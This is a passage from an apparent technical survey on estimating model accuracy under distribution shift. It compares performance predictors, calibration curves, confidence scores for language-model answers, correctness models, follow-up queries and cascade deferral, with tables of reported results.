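where T and P are the sizes of the test and production sets, and t and p are the numbers of test and production instances in its cluster. With 1,000 test and 3,000 production instances, a cluster with 100 test and 600 production instances gets a weight of 2, and a cluster with 300 of each gets 1/3. Dividing by the smallest weight then gives six copies of each test instance in the first cluster and one copy of each in the second. Because the clusters depend on the raw features, a predictor built on a resampled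 test set is no longer strictly blackbox.

The results are areas under a curve that plots the error of the accuracy estimate against the number of new labels, so a smaller area is better. This is not the curve used to calculate AUROC. If the error falls in a straight line from ten percentage points to zero over 100 labels, the area is 500, compared with 200 if it starts at four points.

| Accuracy estimate | All splits | Moderate (30–70 and 40–60) | Extreme (10–90 and 20–80) |
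|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 192.2 | 101.1 | 283.2 |
| Resampled test set | 106.2 | 62.3 | 150.1 |
| Table of bins | 104.0 | 48.5 | 159.4 |
| Table of bins, resampled | 86.7 | 50.1 | 123.3 |

The table of bins cut the area by 46% overall, about as much as resampling did. For moderate drift, adding resampling to the table made no real difference. For extreme drift, it cut the area from 159.4 to 123.3, a statistically significant reduction. Grouping loss is a likely reason, because extreme drift also changes the mix of instances within each bin.

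Dropping old labels helped, lowering the average area from 134 to about 111. Choosing instances by standard deviation did not help. When old labels were dropped, the plain table's area was 96.1 with this rule and 93.8 with random choice. This fits the earlier point that the standard deviation does not show which bins need more labels.

Taskazan and colleagues' main result is a saving in labels, which was 100% on the bank and credit card data and 80% on Fashion-MNIST if an error of six percentage points is acceptable. A saving of 100% means that the estimate was already close enough before anyone labelled a new instance, but a developer with no new labels would have no way to know that.

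The simulated drift was also favourable to the method. It only remixed existing data, so the success rate for each kind of instance stayed the same, and every kind made up at least a tenth of the labelled data. The table of bins was the only predictor tested, so these experiments don't show whether a more complex one would have done better.

### Intervals around predicted accuracy

Elder and colleagues compared simple and complex predictors under drift, and also tried to estimate how far off each prediction might be. They trained a third model, the *uncertainty model*, to predict the gap between predicted and true accuracy. Each training example was a drift scenario with a base model, a performance predictor and an unlabelled production set. They used fifteen tabular data sets, training the uncertainty model on fourteen and testing it on the one left out.

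They simulated drift in two ways. *Linear skew* splits the data by one feature and mixes the two sides in opposite proportions. This is much as Taskazan and colleagues did, but it goes as far as no overlap. It produced about 300 scenarios per data set. The *nearest-neighbours* method picks a random instance and removes the 50 to 70% of instances most or least similar to it from either the labelled or the production data. This imitates a group of customers appearing or disappearing. It produced 9,000 scenarios in all.

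If δ is the actual error of the predicted accuracy and u is the width of the interval on each side of it, the cost of one interval is

α·max(δ − u, 0) + (1 − α)·max(u − δ, 0).

With α = 0.9, the penalty is 1.8 for an interval two points too narrow and 0.2 for one two points too wide. The penalties below are averages over values of α from 0.5 to 0.95. The "constant" columns use the same interval width for every scenario, chosen on other data sets.

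| Predictor | Mean error, linear skew (points) | Constant, linear skew | Uncertainty model, linear skew | Constant, nearest neighbours | Uncertainty model, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of bins | 4.38 | 2.11 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Main meta-model | 3.84 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Ten random forests | 4.04 | 1.88 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees with dropout | 4.70 | 2.10 | 1.38 | 1.49 | 1.14 |

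The cost of a constant interval mainly reflects how much the errors vary. If every prediction were off by exactly five points, a constant interval of five points would cost nothing. So the drop from 2.11 for the table to 1.83 for the main meta-model only suggests that the meta-model was more accurate. The mean errors confirm it, but the difference is about half a point. (The paper's main cost table also gives one method for the table of bins a cost of 1.13. This looks like a misprint, because the appendix has 2.13.)

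This half-point advantage may come entirely from extra information rather than complexity, because most of the meta-model's features depend on the raw input, and Elder and colleagues did not test a complex predictor that used only the base model's outputs. Extra information did not always improve the estimate, either. The boosted trees with dropout used the same twelve features as the main meta-model, but their mean error in estimating accuracy was higher than the table's. They were still better for deciding which answers to reject, since they ranked single answers with an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.73 for the table.

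The uncertainty model lowered the loss for every predictor, by 31% for the table of bins and 27% for the main meta-model under linear skew. Intervals based on the bins' standard errors were much worse, with a loss of 2.23, because standard errors don't account for drift. Multiplying all the standard errors by a single factor, fitted to simulated drift on other data sets, lowered the loss to 1.83.

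The uncertainty model's most useful features came from random forests trained to tell test instances from production instances. Using only these features raised the cost at α = 0.9 by 16% compared with using all features, while using only features from the base model's outputs raised it by 30%. The raw data therefore helped here too, by providing a direct measure of how far the production data had drifted.

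### Ranking errors after a shift

A predictor that uses the raw input may also rank answers better after a shift. In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) trained ten sets of boosted trees to predict a base model's errors from the input. Their score adds the average predicted probability of an error to the entropy of that probability. Because the score is not a probability, they tested how well it ranks answers rather than how well it estimates accuracy.

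They trained base models on white wines and tested them on red, and trained others on American heart patients and tested them on patients from several countries. In two other tests, the training data left out women when predicting income and Black students when predicting who passes the bar exam. They tried four kinds of base model on each shift, and the new score had a higher AUROC than the base model's own confidence in 15 of the 16 cases. The average AUROC was 0.78 for the new score and 0.72 for the base model's confidence.

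Drift explains little of the improvement, however. For the income and bar exam data, Lahoti and colleagues also ran the test with all groups in the training data, and the average AUROC rose by nearly as much, from 0.76 to 0.83. All these tasks have two classes, so the top confidence contains all the information in the class probabilities. The gain must come from the input, so this is again more a test of what information the predictor can access than of how complex it is.

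The ten sets of trees tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and Lahoti and colleagues used this disagreement to choose new training examples for the base model. On the heart data, adding 20% of the examples in a reserve set, chosen this way, raised accuracy on the new patients from about 0.6 to 0.9. With the other selection methods, accuracy stayed around 0.7 even after adding 40%.

### When the same score means something else

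Garg and colleagues propose *Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC), a method that uses one confidence score per instance. It sets a threshold on the old labelled data so that the share of instances scoring above it equals the classifier's accuracy on that data. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new instances scoring above the same threshold.

ATC's estimate can differ greatly from that of a table of bins. In the earlier example, 76.2% of the 1,000 labelled answers were correct and 750 had a confidence above 0.6, so the threshold would be just below 0.6. Only half of the 200 new instances score above 0.6, so ATC would estimate an accuracy of about 52%, compared with 66.25% from the table. If the success rate in each bin has not changed, the table's estimate is right and ATC's is about 14 points too low. ATC is more accurate than the table only if the success rates within the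 bins have fallen substantially as well.

This seems to happen often with neural networks. Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that reweights old outcomes by how common their confidence is in the new data. When the weights come from confidence bins, reweighting gives the same result as averaging each bin's old accuracy over the new batch. All three methods use the top confidence after temperature scaling on the old data. The errors below are in percentage points.

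| New data | Average confidence | Reweighting by confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.29 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted images | 11.91 | 10.20 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, distorted images | 8.51 | 10.12 | 2.53 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.46 | 11.05 | 3.95 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 26.96 | 14.49 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.87 | 31.53 | 20.12 |

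Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so a test can include kinds of objects that belong to a known class but were missing from the training data. Reweighting was off by more than 25 points on these new subgroups. Such large errors mean that the share of correct answers at a given confidence had changed. For the Amazon reviews, where this share changed less, reweighting was almost as good as ATC.

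ATC has no general guarantee either. Garg and colleagues prove that it works in a simple model where a misleading feature becomes more or less common, but they also describe a different change in that model that makes ATC's accuracy estimate too high. ATC's errors of 14 and 20 points on new subgroups would be too large for most uses.

Learning from examples of one kind of drift only partly helps to predict accuracy under another. A method that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in average confidence was off by 24.4 points on new subgroups in Living-17. When Garg and colleagues fitted a regression to labelled examples of drift in the familiar subgroups, the error fell to 13.3 points. ATC's error was 10.2 points without any such examples. Elder and colleagues' uncertainty model may also be less reliable under other kinds of drift, because it learned only from simulated covariate shift.

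A score's meaning can also change with the class mix, because the same score can imply different accuracy for different classes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. A correction shared by all classes can match the overall accuracy on the old data, but it becomes wrong when the class mix changes. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and averages several confidence scores computed from the logits. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image. These results are evidence for using more than one score, and MOVAL needs neither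 the raw input nor the network's internals.

### Faults in the data pipeline

A score can also change meaning when the software that prepares the inputs breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Customers might be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the system might fail to match some customers to their listening records and fill in zeros, in which case those customers are as loyal as before. The model's inputs show low activity in both cases.

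They simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of customers who leave that it finds. One method reweighted old customers to match the new inputs, which assumes that the customers changed. The other, *optimal transport*, matched each new record to an old one and reused the old label, which assumes that only the records changed.

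| Actual change | Error if assuming no change | Error of reweighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records go missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds but is worse than doing nothing when it doesn't, which illustrates Garg and colleagues' impossibility result. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), which also estimates labels by transport, acknowledges that estimation without labels is possible only with additional constraints on the shift.

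Leest and colleagues get the missing information from the pipeline itself, since many systems log which records failed to match or how old a stored value is. Their method reproduces these faults on old labelled data, then reweights that data using only the features the faults did not affect. On twelve tabular data sets with simulated missing values, its error in estimating accuracy was 1.70 percentage points, compared with 2.55 for reweighting alone and 3.38 for assuming no change. On the customer data, the three errors were 2.95, 4.87 and 13.45.

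These tests assumed that the developer had identified every fault. When Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and gave the method information about only some of them, the error grew with the number left out. In a twelve-week simulation, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of customers who left almost doubled. The faults did not cause that fall, and the labels that would have revealed it arrived only after 37 days. Leest and colleagues describe the simulation as an illustration rather than evidence from a working deployment.

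Lahoti and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann that looks for errors caused by data processing, such as missing or wrongly entered values. The method depends on a developer anticipating the typical faults and specifying them in code.

### Drift alarms from hidden activations

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use a whitebox predictor to detect drift and then buy new labels. Their base models are safety classifiers, which decide whether to pass or block an exchange between a user and a language model. A linear probe reads the classifier's final hidden state and estimates the probability that its decision breaks the written policy of the company using it. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" decisions because a wrong "safe" decision lets something harmful through, while a wrong "unsafe" decision blocks something harmless.

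Averaging the probes' estimates gives the classifier's error rate, but only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic. Sandoval and Topcu therefore also use the estimates to trigger an alarm. They measure how often the estimated probability of a correct decision is low and compare this with the rate in traffic without drift. The alarm goes off when a running total of the excess passes a threshold. It can miss a change in accuracy that doesn't affect how often the estimates are low.

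The experiments simulated drift by leaving ten categories of harmful content out of the probes' training data and then mixing one at a time into the traffic in growing amounts. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, and the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic when it did. The system then labelled fresh examples and refitted the probes, leaving the classifier unchanged. In 79 runs, this returned the shares of harmful content caught and harmless content blocked to within a set tolerance of their earlier levels. The other 21 runs needed either a retrained classifier or more labels than the budget allowed.

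## Experiments on language models using outputs only

The safety classifiers that Sandoval and Topcu tested choose between two labels, so they have a class-probability vector like any other classifier. A language model that writes an answer gives probabilities to possible next tokens instead, and many different strings can express the same answer. A performance predictor for written answers therefore needs a different confidence score. Most studies use token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, or a score called P(True).

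### Confidence scores for written answers

Multiple-choice questions are closest to ordinary classification. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) rescales the probabilities of the permitted labels so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.3, "B" 0.1, and "C" and "D" 0.05 each, with the other half spread over tokens that are not labels. Its confidence in "A" is then 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

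For free text, they use the negative log-likelihood,

−Σ ln pₜ, summed over the tokens of the answer,

where pₜ is the probability of token t. A lower value means more confidence. The sum grows with the length of the answer, so long answers look less certain than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens has a total probability of 0.73 and one of ten tokens has 0.35. The probability can also be low just because the model could have phrased the same answer in several ways.

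Stated confidence avoids token probabilities altogether. The user asks the model to write down a percentage, which works with any commercial service.

A user can also measure confidence from text alone by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. Suppose ten samples give "Paris" six times, "It is Paris" twice and "Lyon" twice. Counting exact matches with the most common answer gives a score of 0.6, but counting answers with the same meaning gives 0.8. *Semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. No agreement score can detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

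P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The user shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True". If z is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", the score is

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This score requires one more run of the model, but it applies to the answer as a whole, so length and phrasing affect it less. It is a single number, so a developer can feed it to a one-score predictor as they would the top confidence of an image classifier.

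### The same labels for a curve and a selector

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a one-score predictor and a much larger one on the same questions and labels. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. The base model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B, wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, giving 8,000 labelled examples. They used another 500 questions for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

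The simplest predictor is a Platt curve fitted to z on the 500 calibration answers. The second fits a logistic curve to z on the 8,000 training examples, then recalibrates it on the 500 calibration answers. The third, called a selector, is a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights. It reads the question and the proposed answer, and learns from the 8,000 examples to favour "True" when the answer is correct. A Platt curve is then fitted to its output on the 500 calibration answers.

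Terven and colleagues tested all the predictors on the same test answers and, without refitting them, on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries. The selector's figures are averages over three training runs.

| Predictor | AUROC, TriviaQA | Brier score, TriviaQA | AUROC, NQ-Open | Brier score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), uncalibrated | 0.779 | 0.314 | 0.648 | 0.544 |
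| P(True), curve from 500 labels | 0.779 | 0.189 | 0.648 | 0.237 |
| P(True), curve from 8,000 labels | 0.779 | 0.188 | 0.648 | 0.247 |
| P(True), both curves | 0.779 | 0.189 | 0.648 | 0.237 |
| Selector, uncalibrated | 0.852 | 0.161 | 0.787 | 0.179 |
| Selector, calibrated | 0.852 | 0.154 | 0.787 | 0.172 |

A two-parameter curve fitted on only 500 labels removed a large calibration error, and using 8,000 labels made no difference. Like any rising curve, it left the AUROC unchanged. The selector improved both calibration and AUROC, so it must have used information in the text that P(True) leaves out.

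The selector receives the whole question and answer, however, while the curve receives only one number. The selector also has vastly more capacity, so this isn't a clean comparison of simple and complex predictors. Terven and colleagues acknowledge that their control matches only the labels. They did not test a flexible curve on z, which in theory could gain very little. They also did not test a small model that reads the same text, which might have captured some of the selector's gain.

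To see what the better scores are worth, they used a rule with a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one costs τ, and declining to answer scores zero. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

so the system should answer only when p is above τ. They tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Without calibration, P(True) was so overconfident that the system answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions and got 35.7% of those wrong, for an average score of −0.075. With the curve, the average score was 0.024, and with the selector it was 0.042. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9%, while selective risk over all the answers given fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

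| Data and threshold | Coverage, curve | Coverage, selector | Selective risk, curve | Selective risk, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 41% | 23.0% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 20.9% | 0% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 14.7% | 63.2% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 100% | 33.8% |

At the lower threshold, the selector accepted about as many TriviaQA answers as the curve did, but fewer of them were wrong. At the higher threshold, the curve accepted only two answers out of 2,000, because even a high P(True) rarely meant a success rate above 85%. The selector accepted a fifth of the answers, and nearly 89% of those were right.

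On NQ-Open, the selector's average score was −0.012, which was better than the curve's −0.031 but still worse than the zero for never answering. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly higher than P(True) achieved on TriviaQA. However, its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, fewer than 35% of the accepted answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were.

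Part of this loss comes from grading errors. The automatic check counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer. Terven and colleagues had 150 responses reviewed, and 40 that the check had marked wrong were right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA, but it raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than not answering.

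They also tried to repair the base model, an option that exists for image classifiers too, by using reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-14B to reply "IDK" when unsure. Twelve training runs took almost 24 hours, compared with under two for the three selectors. The best of the four training recipes had an average score of 0.009 on TriviaQA, and the ranking of the recipes changed from run to run. The selector was faster and better in this setup, but this doesn't show that such training can't work, because the model was trained on fewer questions (504 instead of 2,000).

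### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

P(True) uses the base model to judge its own answers, which makes sense only if the model has special information about its own mistakes. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict which of its own answers were correct and, separately, which of the other model's answers were. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

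| Predictor | What it reads | Qwen's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama | question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |
| Qwen | question and answer | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama | question and answer | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every column, even of Llama's answers. It also had a higher MMLU accuracy (83.5% against Llama's 78.3%), and a predictor that can answer a question correctly can check whether the base model gave the same answer.

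The difference in strength between the two models could hide a small amount of self-knowledge. Subtracting the other model's AUROC from the self-prediction AUROC on each model's answers, then averaging the two differences, cancels out Qwen's general advantage. With the question only, the differences are +0.031 and −0.006, an average of about +0.01. With the answer included, they are +0.054 and −0.087, an average of about −0.02. Neither average is convincing evidence of self-knowledge, since the experiment has no error bars. The negative average might arise because a model that got a question wrong tends to assign high confidence to the same wrong answer when it is included in the prompt.

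Untrained models showed the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues had five small models judge one another's answers with P(True), and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It judged Mistral-7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral-7B judged its own. These tests cover what a model can tell from reading a question or an answer afresh, but not the activations it had while writing the answer.

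If the judge doesn't have to be the base model, one judge can assess the answers of many base models and be trained on all of their graded answers. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, with the answering model's name in each prompt, and called the result a generalized correctness model. For comparison, they trained eight separate predictors, each on about 10,000 answers from a single model.

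The shared predictor ranked answers better for all eight base models on both MMLU and TriviaQA. Its average AUROC was 0.866 against 0.825 on MMLU, and 0.901 against 0.869 on TriviaQA. On translating questions into database queries, its lead was 0.053 for one base model and 0.028 for another.

Some of the shared predictor's lead came from longer training, since it had seen eight times as many examples as each separate predictor. Its lead on Llama3.1-8B's answers was 0.033, but fell to 0.018 when both kinds of predictor were trained until they stopped improving.

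The rest probably came from knowledge that applies to any model. In one version of the test, the predictors received only the question and the letter that the base model had chosen. Removing the base model's name from this version lowered the shared predictor's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of a separate predictor. The full version reached an AUROC of 0.876 on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

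A developer who can't fine-tune a model can put the record of past answers in the prompt instead. Xiao and colleagues looked up the five past questions most similar to the new one and gave them to Qwen3-32B, along with the base model's answers and whether each was right. With Google's Gemma3-27B as the base model, this raised the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's stated confidence from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.166 to 0.119. The examples didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B. The method took about 2.6 seconds per answer, while the fine-tuned predictor took 0.125 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.865 on the same answers.

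### What added calibration does for a trained predictor

Fine-tuning already calibrates a predictor if the new answers resemble the training data. After training on TriviaQA, the shared predictor had an average expected calibration error of 0.023 on that dataset. Xiao and colleagues then tried seven calibrators on the predictor's scores, using 5% of the data, or about 700 labels. Temperature scaling and a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) each lowered the error by less than 0.003 on average. Isotonic regression raised it by 0.005 and a Platt curve by 0.013. The Platt curve was fitted to probabilities rather than log-odds, so it can't leave well-calibrated scores unchanged, which may be why it raised the error.

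Recalibration helped much more on a new data set. When Xiao and colleagues trained the shared predictor on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a separate predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the separate predictor. Fitting a spline to 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the shared predictor's error to 0.031.

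Terven and colleagues' selector had a similar problem on NQ-Open, where it ranked answers far better than P(True) but accepted too many wrong ones. Recalibrating it on a few hundred labelled NQ-Open answers might have made its probabilities accurate. The system would then answer only when the expected score was positive, so its average score should be at least zero, though perhaps not much higher.

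Fine-tuning settings also matter. With 16 examples per training step, one of the separate predictors had a calibration error of 0.025. With one example per step, its yes-or-no predictions were right slightly more often (81.0% instead of 79.2%), but its calibration error rose to 0.146.

### Follow-up questions

Commercial models' weights are usually secret, but users can still ask the models follow-up questions. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use such questions to predict whether a model's answer is correct. After the model answers, they ask it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it can explain its answer, and record the probability of "yes" for each. They also record the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer and, for multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the options.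 They combine all these features with a logistic regression.

The table compares its AUROC with that of two simpler scores. One is similar to P(True): the probability of "yes" to a single question about confidence, asked after the model answers. The other is the better of two agreement scores, exact agreement and semantic entropy. Natural Questions is the source of NQ-Open, SQuAD has questions about short passages, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and CodeContests has programming problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are older OpenAI models.

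| Base model and task | One confidence question | Best agreement score | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, Natural Questions | 0.798 | 0.666 | 0.953 |
| Llama3-70B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.528 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.669 | 0.706 | 0.676 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 0.539 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 0.678 | 0.696 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
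| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.453 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| GPT-3.5, CodeContests | 0.424 | 0.535 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CodeContests | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.792 |

The follow-up questions gave very large gains for Llama3-70B. The method is meant for closed models like the two from OpenAI, but for those, a single agreement score did better in three of the four comparisons on Natural Questions and SQuAD, without any training. The follow-up questions were clearly better on programming for both OpenAI models and on mathematics for GPT-4o-mini, where the agreement scores were barely better than chance. On mathematics for GPT-3.5, semantic entropy was almost as good as the follow-up questions. Agreement is an especially poor guide for programs, since two correct programs rarely look alike.

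Sam and colleagues also replaced the logistic regression with a five-layer neural network that used the same features. This is one of the cleaner tests of simple against complex predictors, because only the type of predictor changed. Across seven tasks and two sizes of Llama3, the network had a higher AUROC than the logistic regression in nine of the 14 cases and a lower one in five. No difference was larger than 0.03, and the network's average gain was about 0.003.

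Asking more questions improved the predictions considerably more than using a more complex predictor did. For Llama3-8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of around 0.90 and all 50 gave 0.949, while the time per answer rose from 0.17 to 0.89 seconds. When Sam and colleagues replaced the questions with unrelated text, the model's "yes" probabilities still helped predict whether its answer was right, though usually less well. It is therefore safer to weight the replies by past outcomes than to assume they are true.

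The weights partly carry over to new data. With Llama3-70B, a predictor trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.896 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.953 for one trained on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, a predictor trained on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.894 for one trained on SQuAD. If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the user can estimate them by asking each question several times and counting the yeses. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

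### Estimating the score on a whole task

Developers sometimes want to know how well a language model will do on a new task before anyone has labelled any examples. Fu and colleagues sort the model's confidence scores on the unlabelled examples and use evenly spaced percentiles as a profile of the task. A meta-model learns from other tasks how such profiles relate to accuracy, then predicts the language model's accuracy on the new task as a whole. It does not estimate the chance that a particular answer is right.

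*Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (Wang, Sui and colleagues, 2024) extended the method and compared four kinds of meta-model on 13 text-generation tasks and five language models. It used two profiles, one of the negative log-likelihood of the answers and one of *perplexity*, which here measures how predictable the input was to the model. The errors below are in points of F1, which scores overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100.

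| Meta-model | Both profiles | Log-likelihood only | Perplexity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 7.30 | 9.10 | 11.68 |
| Neural network | 5.30 | 6.52 | 9.19 |
| Random forest | 4.72 | 6.90 | 11.21 |
| Boosted trees | 5.42 | 7.17 | 14.36 |

With both profiles, the errors of the neural network and the two tree methods were within 0.7 points of each other, less than the standard deviation of any of them. Only the nearest-neighbour method, which averages the scores of the three most similar past cases, was clearly worse. Its error was higher than the 6.74 points obtained by always predicting the average score on the training tasks. Adding the second profile lowered the random forest's error by 2.2 points. Labelling 32 examples of the new task and scoring those gave an error of 5.14 points, so the best meta-model made roughly that much labelling unnecessary.

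Garg and colleagues' ATC did well on distorted images, but here it was off by almost 40 points. Its confidence threshold has to come from other tasks, and a log-likelihood that indicates a good answer on one task may indicate a bad one on another.

Fu and colleagues also tried linear meta-models but left them out because they were much worse than the nearest-neighbour, neural network and boosted-tree versions. By contrast, a linear model was enough for the follow-up questions. The inputs and target differ between the two cases, since a profile describes a whole task and its relation to accuracy need not be linear.

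### Predicting success before the model answers

A predictor that reads only the question can make its prediction without running the base model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' assessors work this way. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B on MMLU and measured how much lower a predictor's AUROC is when it doesn't see the model's answer.

| What the predictor reads | Trained on this model only | Trained on eight models |
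|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Much of what a predictor can learn about whether an answer is correct comes from the question alone. Records of how other models answered also help, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If the predictor sees the chosen letter, it can check the answer against its own knowledge. The full text of the answer adds the model's reasoning and phrasing.

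Models need training to predict, before answering, whether they will be correct. Sam and colleagues found that without it, Llama3 models' confidence before answering was barely better than chance on Natural Questions and SQuAD, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.56.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses an automated procedure to rate each question on 18 interpretable scales, each measuring how much of a particular ability or kind of knowledge the question requires. A predictor then uses these ratings to estimate whether a language model will answer correctly. It worked better than predictors built on text embeddings or fine-tuning, especially for new tasks.

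### Passing questions to a larger model

A *cascade* sends each question to a small, cheap model first and passes some of them on to a larger one. The usual rule is to pass on the questions where the small model's confidence is lowest. But the aim is to find the questions where the larger model would help most, which is not quite the same thing. If q₁ is the small model's chance of being right, q₂ the larger model's chance, and c the gain in accuracy that would justify the extra cost, the best rule is to pass the question on when

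q₂ − q₁ > c.

Confidence estimates only q₁. Suppose questions come in three equally common types, and the budget allows a third of the questions to go to the larger model.

| Type of question | Small model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The small model is right 60% of the time. Even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, the usual rule raises accuracy to only 61.7%, because it sends the obscure questions to the larger model, which can't answer them either. Sending the moderate questions instead raises accuracy to 71.7%. If the larger model were right on 95% of the obscure questions too, the usual rule would be the best one, with an accuracy of 81.7%.

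A small model's confidence is enough to decide which questions to pass to a larger model when the larger model is about equally good at everything, or more generally when its advantage shrinks steadily as the small model's confidence rises. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) derived the optimal rule and found that confidence often works remarkably well in practice. Learned rules did better when the larger model was good only at some inputs, when some labels were wrong, and when the data had shifted. Wrong labels matter because both models will usually appear to fail on a question with a wrong reference answer, so passing it on gains nothing.

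A learned rule needs graded answers from both models to the same questions, so its training data takes more work to collect than an ordinary performance predictor's. A developer can first check whether the rule is likely to help by running both models on a few hundred labelled questions, sorting the questions into bins by the small model's confidence, and measuring the larger model's gain in each bin. If the gain falls as confidence rises, the usual rule already passes the bins to the larger model in the right order. If the gain peaks in the middle, as in the table, the least confident answers are the wrong ones to pass on, and recalibrating the small model's confidence won't change their order.

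## Experiments on language models using hidden states

A developer who runs an open language model can read its *hidden states* as well as its text and token probabilities. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that a probe can take as input. In image classifiers trained on clean labels, the probes of Chen and colleagues did not improve predictions beyond what the top confidence alone gave. Language models might be different, because a written answer has no standard confidence score that works as well as an image classifier's. A fair comparison must treat the outputs as carefully as the hidden states, by choosing a good confidence score, calibrating it on labelled answers, and using the information in the visible text.

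### The case for hidden states

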